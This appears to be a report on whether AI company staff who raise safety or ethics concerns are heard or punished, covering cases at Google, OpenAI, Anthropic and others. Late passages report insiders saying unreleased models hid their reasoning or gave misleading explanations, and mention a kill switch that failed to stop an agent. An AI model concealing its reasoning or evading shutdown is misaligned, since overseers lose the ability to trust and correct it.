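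Another interviewee, whom the study calls Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he realised that if a serious problem surfaced close to a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower and would have no protection. Nobody had punished him and no such problem had come up yet, but the company lost the person most likely to object if one did.

Staff also struggled when they had no numbers to support their concerns. The same intern worked at a company that depended on user engagement, and his team had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restraining it. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position in 2025, when they thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off but the user ratings looked good. Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI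 Ethics Labor* that the usual methods of AI ethics make this worse by favouring what people can quantify over lived experience.

Staff had more success when they raised concerns early in a product's design or presented them as quality problems. One interviewee hardly ever used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product instead. Presenting a concern as a quality problem works well when a model gives bad advice, but it is less useful to someone who thinks a model is dangerous because it works so well.

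For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people, most of them experienced engineers, about ethical concerns over software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. They distinguish concerns about a bug, a feature, a whole product and the company's reason for existing, and found that concerns were harder to resolve when they called more of the business into question. When an engineer reported a problem with crane safety, the company investigated enthusiastically and traced it to a data-entry error. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to the loans, because he would have been asking the founders to close the company.

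Concerns at a frontier developer also vary in how much they threaten the company's plans. A tester who reports a misconfigured test environment can expect thanks, because hardly anyone gains from leaving it that way. A tester who says a finished model shouldn't launch is challenging a product, and one who wants the company to stop training is challenging its whole plan. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it acts on most of its employees' safety concerns, even if it rejects nearly all of those that would prevent a launch.

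Some of the engineers suffered for objecting. One warned that rounding property coordinates could wrongly deny people flood insurance. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned. A director told another interviewee that his contract protected him from dismissal but that his career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

Others got their way. A developer of hospital software refused to rush out an update he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. A machine learning researcher worried that software for identifying faces would be used for surveillance. He argued that the team was too small for the project, and persuaded his managers to build software that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Because he gave that reason, the company's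 records might show a staffing problem and no ethical concern.

Money and immigration status affected who could risk objecting. Engineers with savings or no dependants found it easier to refuse work, while people on US work visas may have to leave the country if they can't find another job quickly. Rival companies compete to hire famous AI researchers, so an employer's treatment of them is weak evidence of how it would treat a junior engineer on a visa.

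The participants chose to take part in a study about ethical concerns, so their stories show what can happen to people who object, but not how often it happens. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 software developers used by researchers in Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current employer, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". The question was hypothetical, but the result suggests that silence at work doesn't always mean approval.

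Many people at frontier developers may not know where to take a concern. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes a survey by the nonprofit AIWI in which most of the insiders who responded didn't know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy. About half weren't confident they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. That is understandable, since an engineer who works on one part of a system may see a strange result without knowing what other teams have already checked.

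Conditions don't seem to have changed completely since 2019. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners over six years and found that their organisations still supported them unevenly.

The record is worse for people who take a concern outside the company. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers in several industries and found that speaking up harmed the career prospects of 13 to 17 of them (43% to 57%). Four received death threats. These figures probably overstate the risk for an employee who only tells her manager about a faulty test, because the cases were well enough known to study and the whistleblowers tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies over time.

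### Google and Microsoft

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who worked on AI ethics at Google, left the company in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Neither side disputes that she wanted to publish criticism of the technology.

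Her departure affected people who had no part in the dispute. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed cited it as evidence that people from marginalised backgrounds take a risk when they do this work. A company can therefore discourage other employees from objecting even if it has a good answer to the original complaint, particularly when it can't discuss a personnel matter in public.

Google continued to build large language models. When it prepared to launch Bard in 2023, its reviewers warned that the chatbot wasn't ready. Senior leaders heard the warning but accepted only part of it, approving the launch as an experiment with stronger guardrails. It is less clear what happened to the individual reviewers.

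Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that modern AI is built on, left Google in 2023. He wanted to speak about misinformation, job losses, autonomous weapons and the possibility that AI might one day threaten humanity, and according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025), he felt he had to leave the company to do so. Feeling obliged to leave is different from being punished, and Hinton was at the end of a very successful career, so he had less to lose by leaving than most people would. But his departure suggests that even a scientist of his standing didn't think he could be both a Google employee and a frank critic of AI.

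The same paper argues that for-profit companies must "by definition" put profit ahead of responsible AI. This is too strong, because executives often disagree about what will be profitable, and a public quarrel with a respected researcher also hurts the company. More plausibly, a concern fares badly when acting on it would definitely hurt the business this quarter and ignoring it might hurt the business later.

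A Microsoft engineer reported that Copilot Designer, an image generator, was producing harmful content alongside images of children. According to *AI Whistleblower Protections*, an online reference article, he allegedly suffered retaliation and the company didn't fix the problem. This is one side's account, and establishing how managers handled his report would require Microsoft's records.

### OpenAI

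OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The team's two leaders resigned that same month. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups.

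OpenAI didn't dismiss Leike, and he soon found a similar job at Anthropic, but he didn't get the larger share of OpenAI's attention and resources that he had wanted for safety research. The company had already refused his team some of the computing it had promised. Moving the researchers into other groups could in principle have given them more influence over products, but it also removed the one group whose leaders could be held responsible for solving the whole problem.

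Other senior people left OpenAI that year. John Schulman, a co-founder who worked on alignment, went to Anthropic in August. Lilian Weng, who led safety work, left in November and later joined a start-up founded by Mira Murati. Miles Brundage also resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the AGI readiness team he had led. These moves show that experienced safety researchers could find work elsewhere, and that a company that disappoints them may strengthen a competitor. They don't prove on their own that anyone disagreed with OpenAI about safety, since people change jobs for many reasons.

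The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, also in 2024, comes closer to punishment. *AI Whistleblower Protections* says OpenAI fired him after he warned that its security was "egregiously insufficient", but OpenAI has denied that the warning was the reason. The warning and the dismissal are undisputed, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would have dismissed him anyway. The best evidence would be messages showing when managers first considered dismissing him and how they treated other employees accused of similar conduct. OpenAI began its largest known security effort two years later, after the Hugging Face incident, so his warning probably wasn't a major cause of it.

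David Robinson, whose job as OpenAI's Safety Transparency Lead involved explaining its safety work to outsiders, left after more than three years. In an October 2026 essay in *The Atlantic*, he called the company's safety culture broken. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises his argument that OpenAI guarantees failures by fixing problems only after they emerge. He cites the Hugging Face incident and a later one in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who build systems so that no single fault or human error causes a disaster.

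Robinson writes that he should have stayed at OpenAI and fought for a different approach, but that the company's speed made this next to impossible. He doesn't claim that OpenAI forced him out. Ali and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023, when co-workers liked the ethics staff but had no time for them. Robinson's complaint about culture is hard to test from outside, but his complaint about a failed switch is more specific, and OpenAI described its Control Room switch the month after his essay. OpenAI had been strengthening its controls since the summer, so the essay probably didn't cause the change. But by adding barriers and a faster switch, the company has accepted at least some of what he says was missing.

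### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

People have also left Anthropic, which presents itself as the more careful company, over the dangers of AI. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had quit before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. He gave up money to leave, which is a good reason to believe he was sincere, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had mistreated or ignored him. The same month, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, so Coxon and his employer may have disagreed less about the danger than about whether Anthropic should keep building the technology.

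An earlier departure is even harder to classify. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that an Anthropic researcher was leaving, in part to write poetry. The newsletter places him among AI experts who were warning about AI, some by resigning in protest. It also mentions that many xAI employees had announced they were leaving. A wave of departures can mean staff are worried about safety, but it can also follow a change of managers or a better offer from a rival.

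The evidence about xAI consists mostly of promises. Its safety framework says employees may anonymously report failures to comply with it, "with protections from retaliation", and may tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave this part of the framework a score of 75% and asked for more detail. The score is for the written policy and doesn't measure how managers treat employees who rely on it.

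There is even less public information about Meta's AI staff. Ali and colleagues cite "move fast", one of Meta's corporate values, as an example of how companies put rapid innovation first, but they disguise where their interviewees worked, so readers can't tell whether any of them were describing Meta. OpenAI has had more public quarrels, a lawsuit in which its former executives testified under oath, and years of attention from reporters, so the shortage of accounts from Meta and xAI doesn't show that they treat critics better.

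### People who spoke up and stayed

In June 2024, 13 people signed the "right to warn" letter, which said that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". In 2026, more than 1,100 AI company staff signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Two of their employers endorsed it, which would make it hard for those two companies to dismiss staff for signing.

Some of the signatories criticised their own industry in statements attached to the letter. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that the pace of AI development "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". When Amodei published his September essay, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "the speed of development is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", in a post quoted by Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous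 They Can’t Control* (2026).

This is evidence that employees of some frontier developers can say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. But Hubinger was agreeing with his chief executive, and the letter asked for something that two employers also wanted. A better test of a company's tolerance would be whether an employee who publicly opposed one of its planned launches still had the same job and prospects a year later.

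Staff were more guarded when they criticised their own executives. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported warnings about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. These people said the models were far more capable than the public ones and that researchers had no reliable way to control them in tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

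The sources didn't give their names, perhaps because they feared retaliation, and perhaps also because they were revealing confidential facts about unreleased models, which the signatories of the letter had no need to do. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders can't yet check the claims because the companies keep the details of those models secret. The number of sources also doesn't show how common their views are. The two dozen people were involved in debates at two companies, and they would make up only about half a per cent of the staff at Anthropic alone, which has about 5,000 employees.

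OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". Neither reply directly addresses the fear that executives would choose profit, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that the Axios report included no response on that point. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly.

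Anthropic disclosed its training delay in October, before the Axios report, so the report can't have caused it. Employees may well have argued for the delay internally before then, but the press rarely reports private arguments that succeed.

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its developers needed more time to bring the model up to the company's safety standards. OpenAI deserves credit for putting those standards ahead of the release, but the delay is weaker evidence of how it treats an employee who objects when her managers think a model has passed.

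The table compares the main public cases.

| Who | Concern | What happened to the person | What happened to the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | Risks of large language models | Left; she says Google fired her, Google says she resigned | Google kept building them |
| Bard reviewers, Google, 2023 | The chatbot could cause harm | Unclear | Leaders launched it with stronger guardrails |
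| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2023 | Misuse of AI, lost jobs and a threat to humanity | Left in order to speak freely | Wide publicity, but no clear effect on Google |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Safety ranked below products | Resigned and joined Anthropic | OpenAI disbanded his team |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | Weak security | Dismissed; OpenAI denies that the warning was the reason | Largest known security effort came two years later, after an incident |
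| Engineer, Microsoft | Harmful output from an image generator | Allegedly suffered retaliation | Allegedly not fixed |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Safety work only reacts to failures | Left | OpenAI added controls, probably for other reasons |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | AI could kill everyone | Resigned before his shares vested | Amodei called for a slower pace the same month |
| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, 2026 | AI is moving too fast | Two employers endorsed the letter | Voluntary pauses, but no binding limit |

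Most of the dismissals and alleged retaliation in the table date from before 2026, while the clearest support from employers is recent. Companies may have become more tolerant, or staff in 2026 may have been asking for things their executives had already decided to support. Either way, employees who wanted the whole industry to slow down were treated better than those who accused their own company of neglecting safety.

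### The people nobody hears from

People who leave a company in anger have a reason to write about it, and newspapers have a reason to publish their accounts. Public cases make companies look worse than they are because they leave out engineers whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem. But they also leave out employees who noticed a danger and said nothing because they needed their salary, shares or visa, which makes companies look better than they are. Nobody knows whether more employees spoke up and saw the problem fixed or kept quiet.

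The academic studies have the same difficulty. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants wouldn't let the researcher record them. Rakova and colleagues found some of their participants through recommendations from earlier ones, which can produce a group of people who know each other and have similar complaints. Some of their interviewees had left their organisations within a year, but the researchers don't report how many left because of how the company treated them.

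Anonymous reports fill part of the gap. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 selected anonymous cases that the organisation tracked between March 2025 and February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. That is more than all the named cases it had documented in nearly a decade. More people may be worried, more may be afraid to give their names, or reporters and AIWI may have become better at finding them. By contrast, 13% of the whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* reported anonymously. The difference may come largely from how researchers find cases, since a person's career is much easier to study when their name is known.

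AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey, developed with Coventry University, to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI asks what concerns people have, what stops them from raising them and how their companies evaluate them. To exclude outsiders, it also asks about small details that only staff at these companies should know. The survey could supply the first useful evidence about xAI and Meta. It will still attract people with strong feelings about the subject, and it can't track whether people who raise concerns are later promoted.

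A company could itself compare the careers of safety staff who formally objected to a release with those of safety staff who didn't. It would take everyone who worked on safety in a particular year and look at their pay, promotions and departures two years later. An outside auditor could publish the result without naming anyone. The comparison would need to account for earlier performance ratings, because people with good judgement may be more likely both to be promoted and to object. If those who objected still left sooner or rose more slowly than similar colleagues, that would suggest the company's written policies weren't protecting them.
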